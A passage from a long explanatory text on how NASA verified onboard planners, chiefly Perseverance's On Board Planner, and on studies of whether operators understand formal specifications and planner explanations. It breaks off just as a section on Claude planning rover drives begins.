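The last obstacle is expertise, because engineers have to know both the spacecraft and the mathematics well enough to build a model that includes the right details and that a tool can still analyse. For the Curiosity rover, world-class specialists in formal methods analysed how parallel parts of the software interact. Few missions can count on such help. Plan checking has the advantage here because a team can run VAL every day once somebody has written the model.

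Chien nevertheless thinks that space autonomy will need formal methods, because testing can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. Even the space shuttle's exceptionally well-checked flight software had about 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines of code. At that rate, the 56,000 lines of Perseverance's onboard scheduler would contain five or six defects.

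## How space missions made onboard planners verifiable

NASA has run planning software on spacecraft since 1999 but has proved little about it. Its engineers have instead relied on simple algorithms, tight limits on what the planner controls, and long test campaigns. Perseverance, which landed on Mars in February 2021, has the fullest record of this approach, but two earlier missions used parts of it.

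### Remote Agent and the Autonomous Sciencecraft

Remote Agent, the first substantial AI software in space, ran on the Deep Space One probe for about 48 hours in total in 1999. It had a planner that made the schedule, an executive that carried it out, and a program that diagnosed faults and chose how to recover. According to Chien, engineers checked the plans against a logical specification derived from the planner's own model, and against rules generated automatically from the mission's flight rules. Any mistake in the model would also appear in the specification, so only the second check could reveal it, provided the flight rules did not come from the same model.

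The executive ran several tasks in parallel, so it could contain concurrency bugs. These appear only when the steps of different tasks occur in a particular order, so ordinary tests easily miss them. Before the flight, engineers searched for such bugs with the SPIN model checker and found several. An anomaly still occurred in flight, and researchers then used formal methods to isolate the problem in a Java version of the code.

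The Autonomous Sciencecraft was software on the satellite Earth Observing One. It analysed images on board and changed the satellite's plan to take more pictures of whatever looked interesting. NASA intended it as a six-month demonstration but kept it as the satellite's main operations software until 2017. Before the flight, a safety review studied more than 80 ways incorrect operation could harm the satellite.

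The mission could enforce the same flight rule in five places: the operating procedures, the planner, the executive, the basic flight software and the hardware. If two layers each miss one dangerous command in a hundred, and they fail independently, only one in ten thousand gets past both. But the layers were not fully independent, because engineers generated some of the executive's checks from the planner's descriptions of activities and resources. A mistake in those descriptions could make both the planner and the executive miss the same dangerous command.

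Planners took longer to reach Mars. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers proposed the Sciencecraft's planner for the Mars Exploration Rovers in 2007, along with a program for choosing camera targets. The mission approved the targeting program but not the planner. Curiosity's designers also evaluated an onboard scheduler but left it out.

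### Master sequences

Until October 2023, Perseverance worked from master sequences, as earlier Mars rovers had. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) describes a master sequence as a fixed set of instructions for one or more Martian days, or sols. It wakes the rover, starts each activity by calling a lower-level sequence, and shuts the rover down again. The ground team sets the order and timing of everything in advance, including naps and heating.

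Heating is especially hard to predict. Motors and instruments must reach a safe temperature before the rover can use them, and this takes longer on a cold morning. Running the computer drains the battery, so the rover shuts the computer down for parts of the day. The ground team cannot know exactly how cold the motors will be or how long a drive will take, so it makes cautious assumptions, and the rover sits idle when things go better than expected.

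A study of Curiosity found that its activities under-ran their allocations by 28 per cent on average. The rover lost time and energy to these margins, which prevented the kind of plan failures that had taken up much of Sojourner's time.

These margins could also lead teams to cut observations. Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, quotes a report from Curiosity's sol 1170, when the predicted battery charge was too low for the plan. The team decided not to empty a sample from the mineralogy instrument and shortened the weather observations.

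In the example of the rover's afternoon, a cautious master sequence would allow four hours for the drive and then take the short image, which would guarantee 3 points. If the drive took only two hours, the rover would wait for the next two.

### Scheduling by priority

Perseverance had to be more productive per sol than Curiosity, and onboard autonomy was part of the solution (Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 2024). Work on the new planner, On Board Planner, began in 2016.

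Operators now send the rover a plan file instead of a master sequence. The plan can list up to 100 activities, each with its priority, allowed run times, required resources and dependencies on other activities. For example, a set of pictures may have to wait until a drive has finished. The software decides when each activity runs, when the rover sleeps and when the heaters come on.

Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, call the algorithm a "priority-first non backtracking scheduler". It works like this:

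1. Take the activity with the highest priority that is not yet in the schedule.
2. List the times when the operators allow it to run.
3. Remove any times that would break a dependency or exceed a limit, such as peak power, minimum battery charge or the number of sequences that can run at once.
4. Put the activity in one of the remaining slots, together with the heating and waking time it needs. If there is no slot, leave it out.
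5. Go on to the next activity without moving any that are already in place.

This procedure gives the same result as the optimal policy for the rover's afternoon. Suppose the plan file ranks drilling first, the panorama second and the short image third. When the drive ends, the planner schedules the highest-ranked activity that still fits. That is drilling if four hours are left, the panorama if three are left and the short image if two are left. The average is 6.3 points, and the operators only have to write a ranked list.

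A separate program, the plan controller, carries out the schedule and runs about once a second. If the rover is idle, the controller can start a later activity early. If an activity isn't ready, perhaps because a motor is still cold, the controller can delay it. If the delay is too long, the controller cancels the activity's slot and the planner looks for another.

The planner makes a new schedule only in response to certain triggers, which Chien (2025) lists in *Trusted AI on Mars*: a new plan file, the rover waking up, an activity that fails or ends well before or after its expected time, a cancelled slot, and a timer. Small delays therefore don't require a new schedule.

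Bresina and colleagues gave three reasons why a rover could not simply make a new plan whenever the old one failed: slow computers, the need for ground approval of risky actions, and emergencies that need preparation. On Board Planner copes with slow computers by using an algorithm that needs little computation. In its first year, a scheduling run took six seconds on average. It largely avoids the need for new approval because it runs only sequences that the ground team has already written, and decides only whether and when to run them. For emergencies, the rover still depends on the fault protection it had before.

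### Performance the team gave up

An algorithm that never moves an activity after placing it can miss a better schedule. Suppose the rover has five hours left, and the operators rank the three-hour panorama above the two-hour image. The panorama can start at any time, but the image needs the light of the first two hours. If the planner puts the panorama at the start, the image no longer fits, and the rover earns 6 points. Taking the image first would have left time for both and earned 9 points.

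The team accepted such losses because computing time was limited. Perseverance's main processor runs at 133 MHz, and the planner shares it with about 90 other tasks. Parjan and Gaines write that the simplifications make the planner less able to find an optimal schedule but leave much more computing time for the rest of the software. Gaines gives the same reason. Neither says the team chose the algorithm to make it easier for operators to read.

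By the team's formula, the planner's running time grows at most with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the list makes it at most about eight times as long. By contrast, a program that tried every order of 20 activities would have to consider about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, although a good search could skip most of them. The team also saves time by letting the planner consider only part of the list at once. The other activities wait in a queue, called the hopper, until there is room.

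The team's other documented trade-off involved verification as well as performance. Planning takes time, so if the planner placed an activity at the current time, its start time would pass before the schedule was ready. The planner therefore keeps a short period, called the commit window, free of new activities. The plan controller carries out any activities already due to start in that window.

A fixed window must be long enough for a slow run, but most runs are faster, especially late in the day when few activities remain. The researchers built a model that predicted the running time from the number of activities, the expected heating and the length of the previous run. The planner could have used this prediction to shorten the window, but Perseverance flies with a fixed one because, Chien reports, the team decided the gain did not justify more complex software and the work of verifying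 it.

The team probably gave up little by this choice. If the window lasted a minute and a typical run took six seconds, 16 runs a day would leave about 14 minutes unused. The plan controller recovers some of that time by starting activities early when the planner finishes early.

In another case, the team made the software both faster and easier to reason about. An early version calculated heating times with a root-finding routine, which solves an equation by successive approximation. The engineers replaced it with a table lookup, which always finishes in a constant amount of time. They could then argue that the whole scheduler always terminates, because the size of the input limits how long each part can run. This proves that the planner will produce a schedule, but not that the schedule will be good or safe.

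### Limits on the planner

The planner has limited control over the rover. Gaines explains that it cannot change when the rover communicates with Earth or with the orbiters that relay its data. It starts activities by calling sequences, as a master sequence does, and it sends requests for the rover to sleep or wake to the same software that handles those commands from the ground. That software checks that the rover won't be asleep when it should be communicating.

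Other programs check for conflicts between activities and monitor power, battery charge and temperature. Most of these protections already existed to guard against mistakes in commands written by people. The team added monitors for errors in the plan and in the estimated battery charge. As on Earth Observing One, a planner error can damage the rover only if several other checks miss it.

This also reduced what the team had to verify. The planner makes up about 5 per cent of the mission's flight software and has some 45,000 lines excluding comments, 12,000 of them generated automatically. The engineers did not have to show that the planner would never request something dangerous, provided that another part of the software would refuse the request. But this argument works only for dangers the other software can detect, and it would not detect a planner that wasted the whole day on unimportant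 activities.

### Testing a schedule that keeps changing

A team can simulate a master sequence from beginning to end because its timing is fixed. This is much harder with On Board Planner, which revises its schedule an average of 16 times a day, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), an update of the 2025 talk. If each revision had only two possible results, a sol could unfold in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways. In reality, durations, temperatures and battery charge are continuous, so the number has no limit.

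The team therefore tested individual functions rather than whole days. It wrote 154 requirements for the first release and covered them with 32 verification activities, each a group of related tests. A table recorded which tests provided evidence for each requirement. Engineers tried each test in a simple simulator and then in a detailed simulation of the rover's software, which ran six times faster than real time. They used a test bench with two real rover computers when the simulation was not accurate enough.

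One group of tests dealt with dependencies between activities. In one, activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. D could run only after C had either finished or been dropped from the schedule, and E depended on D in the same way. When the tester forced A to fail, the planner removed C and still carried out D and E, as expected. The team planned to build drives this way so that a single failure would not cancel everything after it.

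Another test in this group shows that software can meet its specification and still surprise its users. Under the requirements, any condition about an activity that doesn't exist counts as false, even a negative condition. Suppose B may run only if X is not in the schedule, and the plan file contains no X. An operator would expect B to run, but the software treats the condition as false and leaves B out. This behavior passes verification because it matches the requirements, but validation is needed to determine whether it meets operators' needs.

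The testers also ran the planner on real plans. Perseverance had been working on Mars for more than a year when most of the tests took place, so they could convert its plans from sols 100 to 600 into the new format. This helped because invented tests tend to cover only the situations that testers think of. The sample still came from a few hundred days early in the mission, when the rover was newer and had covered less terrain.

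The campaign found 57 anomalies and resolved all of them. Several of the critical ones involved heating, which Gaines calls by far the most complicated part of the planner. The team resolved some anomalies with workarounds, such as a new rule for operators, instead of correcting them. Workarounds make safety depend less on the software and more on the people who write the plans.

The engineers made little use of formal methods, and Chien mentions no proof in the talk that the planner's schedules are always safe. On Board Planner is therefore verified in a weaker sense than the aircraft networks or the repaired Pong tree. For each requirement, the engineers have evidence from the cases they tested.

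### Introducing the planner on Mars

Operators had years to get used to the new approach. From the day of landing, they prepared plans with a ground program, Copilot, which used the same scheduling algorithms as the onboard planner. The rover itself still ran master sequences. Chien and Hazelrig and colleagues describe the later steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | The test campaign begins |
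| July and November 2022 | The team tries whole plans on a near-identical rover on Earth |
| February to May 2023 | Scientists and engineers hold weekly walkthroughs |
| May to July 2023 | Perseverance runs the planner in three short trials |
| August 2023 | The team holds a final rehearsal with the rover on Earth |
| 5 October 2023 | The planner takes over normal operations |
| May 2024 | The last features that the operations team wanted come into use |

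More than 150 staff completed a seven-session training course, with over ten hours of material, before the changeover. The first release mainly saved energy, and the second let the rover use the saved energy for extra activities during the same sol.

The team also wrote down when it would go back to master sequences. It would reassess if several one-sol plans in a row took 8 to 8.5 hours to prepare on Earth, and it would consider going back if the simulator could not check some of the commands. The standard for heating was stricter, and the team would probably switch back "if thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly".

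None of this happened. The rover returned to master sequences in November 2023, but only because Mars was about to pass behind the Sun, which would interrupt communication. It still needs them for software updates and for safe mode, the minimal state a spacecraft enters after a serious fault. Perseverance collected its first rock sample under the planner's control a week after the changeover, although some people had said sampling would always be too complex and risky for the planner.

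### The daily check

Every plan file still needs approval before it goes to the rover. Hazelrig and colleagues write that the team originally intended to simulate many possible versions of the day and prevent the bad ones. The team now simulates the most likely version, approves the plan and deals with problems as they occur.

They argue that this is enough because the mission's rules exclude most of the possible variety. Most cameras work only in daylight, for instance, and three instruments share one mast and its heaters. Operators also limit which activities can run together and don't give the rover a choice between, say, driving and drilling. They can usually tell from the plan's layout how the day will go, even if some activities change places.

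An operator can tell from the plan file that the rover will drive and then take pictures, but not at what minute each picture will start. That may be enough for most purposes. The weakness is that nobody has simulated the unlikely ways the day could go, and the software's other protections have to handle them.

Operators also had to learn that the planner was "not an 'optimal' planner". It usually starts an activity at the earliest permitted time, even if waiting would save energy, whereas experienced staff had expected it to reduce heating or time awake where sensible. The team trained people to expect this behavior and built ground software that adjusts the permitted times to save energy. In the earlier example, an operator who knows the rule could prevent the panorama from starting before the third hour, and the rover would then get both pictures.

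Some behaviour is harder to predict. The mission uses three models of the rover's power that the team has not reconciled, so they can give different results for the same plan. Operators cannot see workarounds in the heating software, and Hazelrig and colleagues admit that the rover occasionally seems to disobey the laws of physics. In such cases, even someone who knows the algorithm perfectly can make a wrong prediction, because the algorithm uses different numbers from theirs.

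Heating also creates a problem for activities that can start only within a narrow period, because a slightly longer warm-up may make them miss it. When the period is shorter than 15 minutes, a ground program adds an artificial activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, so the rover wakes up and begins heating sooner. This uses extra energy but makes the real activity less likely to be dropped.

### Anomalies in flight

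Gaines reports that flaws in the planner at least partly caused five anomalies during its first year. Two led to the loss of an activity. In one, the planner failed to schedule the activity, though the software was not the only cause. In the other, operators activated a plan in an unusual way through an orbiter, and a flaw made the rover reject the file. Each time, the team was able to use the planner again in the next planning cycle.

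Five anomalies are about as many as one would expect in a program of this size at the space shuttle's defect rate. The comparison is rough because an anomaly is not the same as a defect, and more anomalies may appear in later years.

By September 2025, no anomaly had forced the team back to master sequences, and Chien takes this as confirmation that operators were right to trust the system. This record is good evidence that serious faults are uncommon, but weaker evidence about the rare fault that could end the mission. If each sol had a one in a thousand chance of a fault serious enough to make the team switch back, the rover would still have had about an even chance of completing its first 656 sols without one.

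### How much more the rover achieves

The totals show how much the mission has used the planner. A dash means that the source gives no total for that item.

| | First year | To 25 September 2025 | To December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | Over 200 | 384 | Over 400 |
| Sols | Over 350 | 656 | Over 700 |
| Activities requested by the team | Over 7,000 | 11,864 | Over 12,000 |
| Scheduling runs | Over 6,500 | 10,688 | – |
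| Distance driven | – | 17.4 km | Over 20 km |
| Rock cores | – | 8 | Over 10 |

Perseverance would have driven and collected samples without the planner, so these figures do not measure the planner's benefit. Neither does the rover's most famous discovery under the planner's control, a sample from the rock Cheyava Falls that may preserve signs of ancient microbial life, because a master sequence might have collected it too.

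Other results come closer to measuring the gain. According to Gaines, the planner added nearly 800 metres of driving in its first year, and as much as 75 metres to a single drive, because the rover could keep going when it had time and energy left. Measurements by SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm, also improved. Cautious heating had often left the instrument warmer than ideal, but the planner can start heating later or take the measurement sooner.

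Saved energy is useful only if the rover can store or use it. In the first months, about 20 per cent of the saved energy was wasted because the battery had reached its charge limit. Optional activities, which run only if enough resources are available, let the rover use the energy on the same sol.

Chien describes the team's informal analysis of more than 300 sols, in which 96 per cent of the optional activities ran successfully. The optional activities added about 7.7 per cent to those the team had ordered directly. This figure measures extra activity rather than scientific value, and a brief picture of the sky may be worth much less than a rock core.

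The 96 per cent also shows how cautious the ground team's forecasts still are. Operators mark an activity as optional so that the ground power model doesn't count it, and the rover nearly always has enough energy to run it. The gain therefore comes largely from deciding after the available energy is known, just as the optimal policy for the rover's afternoon depends on how long the drive took, and would not have required a better search algorithm.

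Chien places more value on completing a series of observations that depend on one another in fewer sols, though he gives no figure for this benefit. A rover that finishes the day with more charge can skip some of the sols it would otherwise spend recharging. Preparing a one-sol plan on Earth now takes less than six hours on average, about an hour less than when the planner was introduced.

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reported in October that, according to a paper, the planner had raised Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10 per cent. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) wrote the next day, in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, that the rover's idle time had fallen significantly. The 7.7 per cent from the informal analysis covers only optional activities, so it is compatible with an overall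 gain above 10 per cent but doesn't confirm it.

The Curiosity study gives a rough idea of how much room there was for improvement. If activities take 28 per cent less time than the team sets aside, a rover that recovered all that time could do about 39 per cent more. A gain of 10 per cent would be about a quarter of this. The rest may be out of reach, since energy and data also limit what a rover can do in a sol, and Perseverance may have different margins from Curiosity.

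Running the same plans with and without the planner in control would be a fairer test than comparing the rover's output before and after October 2023, which would not isolate the planner's effect because the terrain, the scientific goals and the rover's age also changed. Parjan and Gaines describe a small same-plan comparison, in which testers took plans from a period of fast driving between sols 385 and 410 and simulated them with the planner in control to see how much farther the rover would have gone.

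## Whether operators understand the plans they are shown

A plan is readable only if people can understand it, so counting its steps or branches cannot confirm that it is readable. Someone has to show the plan to operators and check whether they can say what the system will do.

Operators can understand a plan without being able to predict the planner that made it. Perseverance's staff could read a finished schedule, yet some expected the planner to save heating energy in cases where it didn't. Operators may also trust a planner with a good record without being able to predict it. Understanding, prediction and trust therefore need separate tests. A researcher can test understanding by asking operators what a plan will do, and prediction by changing the plan file and asking what the planner will do with it. To test whether trust is well placed, the researcher has to see whether operators accept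 the software's correct decisions and overrule its wrong ones.

### Capture the flag

Many researchers assume that people can understand rules written in formal logic. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic. None had people other than its own authors interpret the rules.

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for requirements on measured quantities over time. A rule for the rover's afternoon might read

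$$G_{[0,6]}(\text{battery} > 20)\ \land\ F_{[0,6]}(\text{image taken}),$$

where $G_{[0,6]}$ means "at every moment from hour 0 to hour 6" and $F_{[0,6]}$ means "at some moment" in that period. The battery must stay above 20 per cent, and the rover must take an image.

The 62 participants included volunteers from the general public and people from formal methods research groups, and 13 of them counted as familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn from a set of 60. A case showed a game of capture the flag on a grid, with a specification for the blue team's movements. Blue wins by reaching the flag and bringing it home without running into a red player, and the red players never move. Participants had three possible answers:

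- The specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins the game.
- It is invalid, because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid, because blue could meet it and still lose.

On average, participants answered 45 per cent of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so choosing "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

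Participants also made the more dangerous mistake more often. They were usually right about valid specifications, but when blue could follow the rules and still lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reader could make the same mistake with the rover's rule above. If the team wants a picture of a distant rock, the reader may imagine the rover driving there and photographing it, which meets the rule. But the rover could also meet the rule by staying where it is and photographing the ground beside its wheels.

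Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. A small decision tree's shape therefore may not make it readable. Specifications with more symbols or deeper nesting were not significantly harder, although the results leaned slightly that way and even the longest specification had only 49 symbols.

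People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and some of them did badly. As a group they were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. There were only 13 of them, though, so a modest difference could have gone undetected. Among all participants, confidence was higher for correct answers by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so it was almost useless for judging whether an answer was right.

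It is uncertain how much of this applies to a rover team. The participants were new to the game, while rover operators train for months, and Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to real operations. The task was also harder than reading a plan. A plan describes one course of action, perhaps with a few branches, but someone checking a specification has to think of the bad courses of action among all those it permits.

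The experiment is most relevant to validation, because even after a proof, people have to judge whether the specification rules out what they fear, and Siu's participants did worst at this kind of judgment.

### Practice and examples

The evidence that training helps is mixed. Siu and colleagues describe experiments from the 1990s by Rick Vinter, who tested computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. They often used shortcuts from everyday language, especially when the formulas mentioned real objects. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the symbols but not interpret them correctly. In a later study, students on a formal methods course recognised Z's symbols 89 per cent of the time but correctly interpreted incomplete operations only 63 per cent of the time.

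*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested active learning, in which people work with the material instead of only reading it. One group judged STL specifications without active learning, another with it, and a third with active learning and feedback. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and did not differ significantly between the three groups. Accuracy was 20 points higher than in the first experiment, but the increase can't be attributed to active learning, because the group without it did about as well. Active learning may still have had a benefit too small for this experiment to detect.

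People seem to do better when they judge one example at a time. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from Greenman and others, who had asked students and researchers whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those participants were right more often, though they had only two answers to choose from and all had some training. They still found it harder to spot a sequence that violated the formula than one that satisfied it.

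*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method of "active learning" in which the computer learns by choosing what to ask the user. The user of a delivery robot, for instance, never writes or reads a formula. The program shows the user possible sequences of events, the user labels each one as acceptable or not, and the program discards every formula that disagrees with the labels. If each label ruled out half of the remaining formulas, 20 labels would be enough to pick one from a million.

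The method replaces one hard judgement about all possible plans with a series of easier ones, but it needs correct labels. In the simple version just described, a single wrong label would rule out the formula the user wanted. The bias that Siu and colleagues found is still a concern, because a user who tends to approve things may approve an unsafe sequence.

### How a team arrives at its intent

Rover operators have an advantage over Siu's participants because they help write the plan they approve. Chan and colleagues found in interviews that nobody starts the day with a complete statement of what the rover should do. Scientists begin with rough ideas, learn what power and time allow, compare possible plans, and decide what they want as they negotiate.

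Much of operators' understanding of plans depends on people who carry information between groups. Seven of the ten interviewees had coordinating roles. About 40 per cent of the quotations that Chan and colleagues classified concerned connecting scientists with engineers, for example by explaining to engineers why a scientist wants an observation. An engineer who knows the reason may notice when a plan meets the written request but misses its purpose, which the plan file alone would not reveal.

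Although the paper's title refers to "operational trust", the interviews were about planning and negotiation. Chan and colleagues conclude that operators will trust a system more if it analyses risks accurately and communicates them clearly. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not measure trust, and they published two years before Perseverance's onboard planner took over normal operations. The interviews are better evidence of how understanding develops within a team. They also suggest that a team that automates the negotiation along with the scheduling may lose some of the understanding that negotiation produces.

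### Operating a spacecraft at Neptune

In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2022), Castano, Vaquero and colleagues studied what operators would need if a spacecraft made most of its own decisions. They imagined a flyby of Triton, Neptune's largest moon, where plumes may erupt and disappear before anyone on Earth can react. Unlike a rover, a spacecraft on a flyby can't stop and wait for help.

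Before each flyby, the operators state their intent instead of writing a timed sequence. They enter and rank goals, such as mapping Triton or watching for plumes. They also define measures of success, such as observing ten plumes, and describe what may vary, including how long activities take and how likely the camera is to fail. A quick simulation then shows the most likely result. Once the team is satisfied, the software simulates thousands of possible flybys and groups the outcomes, so the operators can see how often each goal succeeds and change the goals if they don't like the results.

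After the flyby, the operators have to reconstruct what happened. With a fixed sequence, they compare the data with a single prediction, and a mismatch suggests a fault. Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* that this doesn't work with an onboard planner, because a small change in temperature or battery charge can lead to a very different schedule that is still correct. The planner can also hide a fault by working around it. For example, if a weak battery makes the planner drop a few minor activities, the flyby may look like a success. The operators therefore pick out the simulations that resemble what the spacecraft did and check its power, temperature and data storage against them.

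The spacecraft can't send back everything its planner knew, so software has to estimate the rest. Suppose it reports no plumes on five flybys. Triton may have been quiet, or the detector may be badly set. Say a plume is visible on half of all flybys, independently each time, and a working detector finds 90 per cent of them. A working detector then reports nothing on 55 per cent of flybys, and on five in a row with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5 per cent. If the team had thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the detector was faulty and would never report anything, that chance is now

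$$\frac{0.05 \times 1}{0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.51.$$

Castano and colleagues use larger models of the same kind, which combine many measurements and track how each part of the spacecraft affects the others.

Six people tried the designs over three days. Two were from the team that created them, and the other four worked on flight projects at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The tools were mock-ups, and a facilitator clicked through them on request. The participants planned a second look at a newly discovered plume that might already have disappeared. They then learned that the spacecraft had found and photographed the plume but had missed the more important of two other targets because of a camera reset.

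The participants generally managed the tasks. The detailed simulations showed a 2 per cent chance of photographing all three targets. One scientist objected that a team could spend a month arguing over which target to give up before learning this, and wanted the detailed results earlier. When the team added a new observation, the chance of getting an existing one fell from almost 100 per cent to 70 per cent, and another scientist felt that the addition had compromised it. The autonomy engineer noted that the team now argued about how to rank activities instead of which ones to include. Participants mostly discussed the timelines and made less use of the diagram of goals and dependencies.

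These findings are useful for designing tools, but they don't show how well the operators understood the spacecraft. Castano and colleagues collected comments and survey answers but did not score the operators' explanations for correctness. They could have, because they wrote the scenario and knew why the spacecraft missed its target.

Their 2023 paper reports that a multi-day simulation "largely validated" the tools and that operators could "confidently interpret" the spacecraft's decisions. Siu's experts were also confident, even when they were wrong. Confidence is therefore poor evidence that a team understands a planner, though it may be a reasonable measure of whether the team is willing to use it.

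The JPL researchers also recommend adding to the team an autonomy engineer who knows both the planner and ordinary operations and can explain either one to people used to the other. This would probably help, though it concentrates the understanding in one person. Chan and colleagues say the software should keep this job simple enough that the specialist does not become a single point of failure.

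### Why an activity is missing

When a schedule contains an activity at a bad time, a user can usually see the problem and add the missing rule. It is harder to see why an activity is absent. The Perseverance team therefore developed Crosscheck, a tool that displays how Copilot, the ground scheduler, built a schedule and explains why an activity did not fit. *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) gives Crosscheck as an example of the explanations that future missions will need. The paper also mentions a scheduler for Rosetta, a European comet mission, that showed users the constraints blocking an observation.

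Perseverance's scheduler is fairly easy to explain because it never moves an activity after placing it. An explanation can go back to the moment when the scheduler tried to place the missing activity. If $W_1,\dots,W_n$ are the sets of start times that each of its constraints allows, the activity fits only if some time belongs to all of them:

$$W_1 \cap W_2 \cap \dots \cap W_n \neq \varnothing.$$

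In the earlier five-hour example, the plan left out a two-hour image because of a three-hour panorama. The image has to start at hour 0 to get early light, but the mast isn't free for it until hour 3 because the panorama is using it.

When the software identifies the conflict, the display can suggest several repairs. The team could allow the image to be taken in later light, start the panorama no earlier than hour 2, or give the image priority. Any of these would fit both activities into the afternoon, but the first might ruin the image. Only the scientist knows whether the light requirement was essential or just a preference.

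Rossi, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Operations for Autonomy*, describe a similar display for decisions made on board. It shows each task's priority, the order in which the planner placed the tasks, and the times that each kind of constraint left open. It also highlights the other tasks that affected a resource. They found that "why" means different things to different members of the team. For instance, a power engineer may want to know what drained the battery, while a scientist may want to know why another observation came first.

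### Why A rather than B?

People often ask for an explanation because they expected something else. Researchers call the question "why A rather than B?" contrastive. Brandão, Canal and colleagues, in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, built a program that answers it for a robot's movements. The user draws the expected route B, and the program does the following:

1. It checks whether B breaks any constraint, such as by hitting an obstacle.
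2. If it does, the program looks for a similar route C that is possible, and asks whether the user meant that.
3. It compares the cost of the planner's route A with the cost of B, or of C if B was impossible.
4. If A is cheaper, the program gives this as the reason. Otherwise, it says that the planner would have needed to start its search closer to the user's route to find it.

In one test, the robot reached for a handle from the side, and the simulated user asked why it did not approach from the front. The suggested route would have hit an object behind the robot. The program found a similar route that avoided the object and replied that the original still had a lower path cost.

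The same questions apply to the rover's afternoon. An operator might ask why the plan includes the panorama rather than drilling. The reason is a time constraint, since drilling takes four hours and only three are left. The rover could take the short image instead, but the panorama has a higher value, at 6 points against 3.

The last step matters most for a planner that is not optimal. In the five-hour example, an operator might ask why the rover took only the panorama instead of the image followed by the panorama. The operator's plan is possible and earns more, and the planner missed it only because it works in a fixed order. Comparing the two plans would explain only that afternoon's choice, but learning about the fixed order also tells the operator how the planner will behave on other days.

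Explaining a failure requires a different search. When no route exists, Brandão and colleagues' program drops constraints in every possible combination and solves each easier problem. When a robot could not grasp a tap, the program reported that the robot would succeed without its speed limit and with the target 15 centimetres away. Three constraints give eight combinations, but 20 give more than a million, so a large schedule needs a more selective search.

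An accurate explanation can still be useless to the person who asked for it. In one message, the program reports that the search began "in the basin of attraction of an infeasible local minimum". This helps a developer, who can start the search somewhere else, but probably not an operator. Every answer also depends on the planner's model, so an explanation should include the numbers behind it, such as the four hours allowed for drilling, so that an operator with better information can object.

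### Planning to meet expectations

Engineers can also have the planner avoid surprising people in the first place. Siu and colleagues cite a definition by Kulkarni and others under which a system is interpretable to the extent that its behaviour matches what a person expects. Explicable planning makes this part of the planner's goal. The planner looks for

$$\min_{\pi}\ \big[\,C(\pi) + \lambda\,D(\pi,\pi_E)\,\big],$$

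where $C(\pi)$ is the ordinary cost of the plan $\pi$, $\pi_E$ is the plan that the observer expects, and $D$ measures how far apart the two are, for example by counting the actions that differ. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much performance the planner will give up to avoid one surprise. At zero, the planner ignores the observer.

Suppose the rover's operators expect a panorama every afternoon, and the planner subtracts $\lambda$ points whenever the rover does anything else. With four hours left, drilling is worth 10 − $\lambda$ and the panorama 6, so the rover drills only if $\lambda$ is below 4. With two hours left, the short image is worth 3 − $\lambda$ and the panorama is worth 0 because the rover cannot finish it.

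| Penalty $\lambda$ | What the rover does | Average reward, before the penalty | Afternoons that surprise the operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Drills, takes the panorama or takes the short image, depending on the time left | 6.3 | 6 in 10 |
| Between 3 and 4 | Drills if 4 hours remain, otherwise starts the panorama | 5.4 | 3 in 10 |
| Above 4 | Always starts the panorama | 4.2 | None |

Removing half of the surprises loses 0.9 points per afternoon, and removing the rest loses another 1.2. The lower rows also show a flaw in the objective. With two hours left, the rover starts a panorama that it has no time to finish, because the operators expect one and a failure they would have predicted does not surprise them.

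These losses follow from the model, but engineers can only learn what real operators expect by asking them. Expectations may differ from person to person. For example, a scientist and a power engineer could disagree about whether the same schedule is surprising.

The planner can also change what the operators expect. Brandão and colleagues call this model reconciliation, in which an explanation corrects the user's picture of the problem so that the better plan no longer looks strange. The operators in the example expect a panorama because nobody has told them that the rover checks the clock. Once they know the three-line rule, they expect what the optimal policy does, and the rover earns the full 6.3 points without surprising them. A policy with 1,500 entries may have no explanation that short, and the team would then have to choose between the penalty and the surprises.

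## Routes planned by a language model and checked before upload

Operators can use a planner that nobody can explain, as long as it writes a plan they can check before anything moves. A large language model is one such planner. It is a neural network trained mainly on text, and engineers can't tell from its internal numbers why it chose one route over another. But its route can be a short list of points on a map.

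JPL tried this arrangement on Mars in December 2025, when Anthropic's language model Claude planned most of the route for two of the Perseverance rover's drives. The accounts come from NASA, whose laboratory ran the demonstration, and from Anthropic. Both had reasons to present it as a success, so neither account is an independent evaluation.

### The drives of 8 and 10 December

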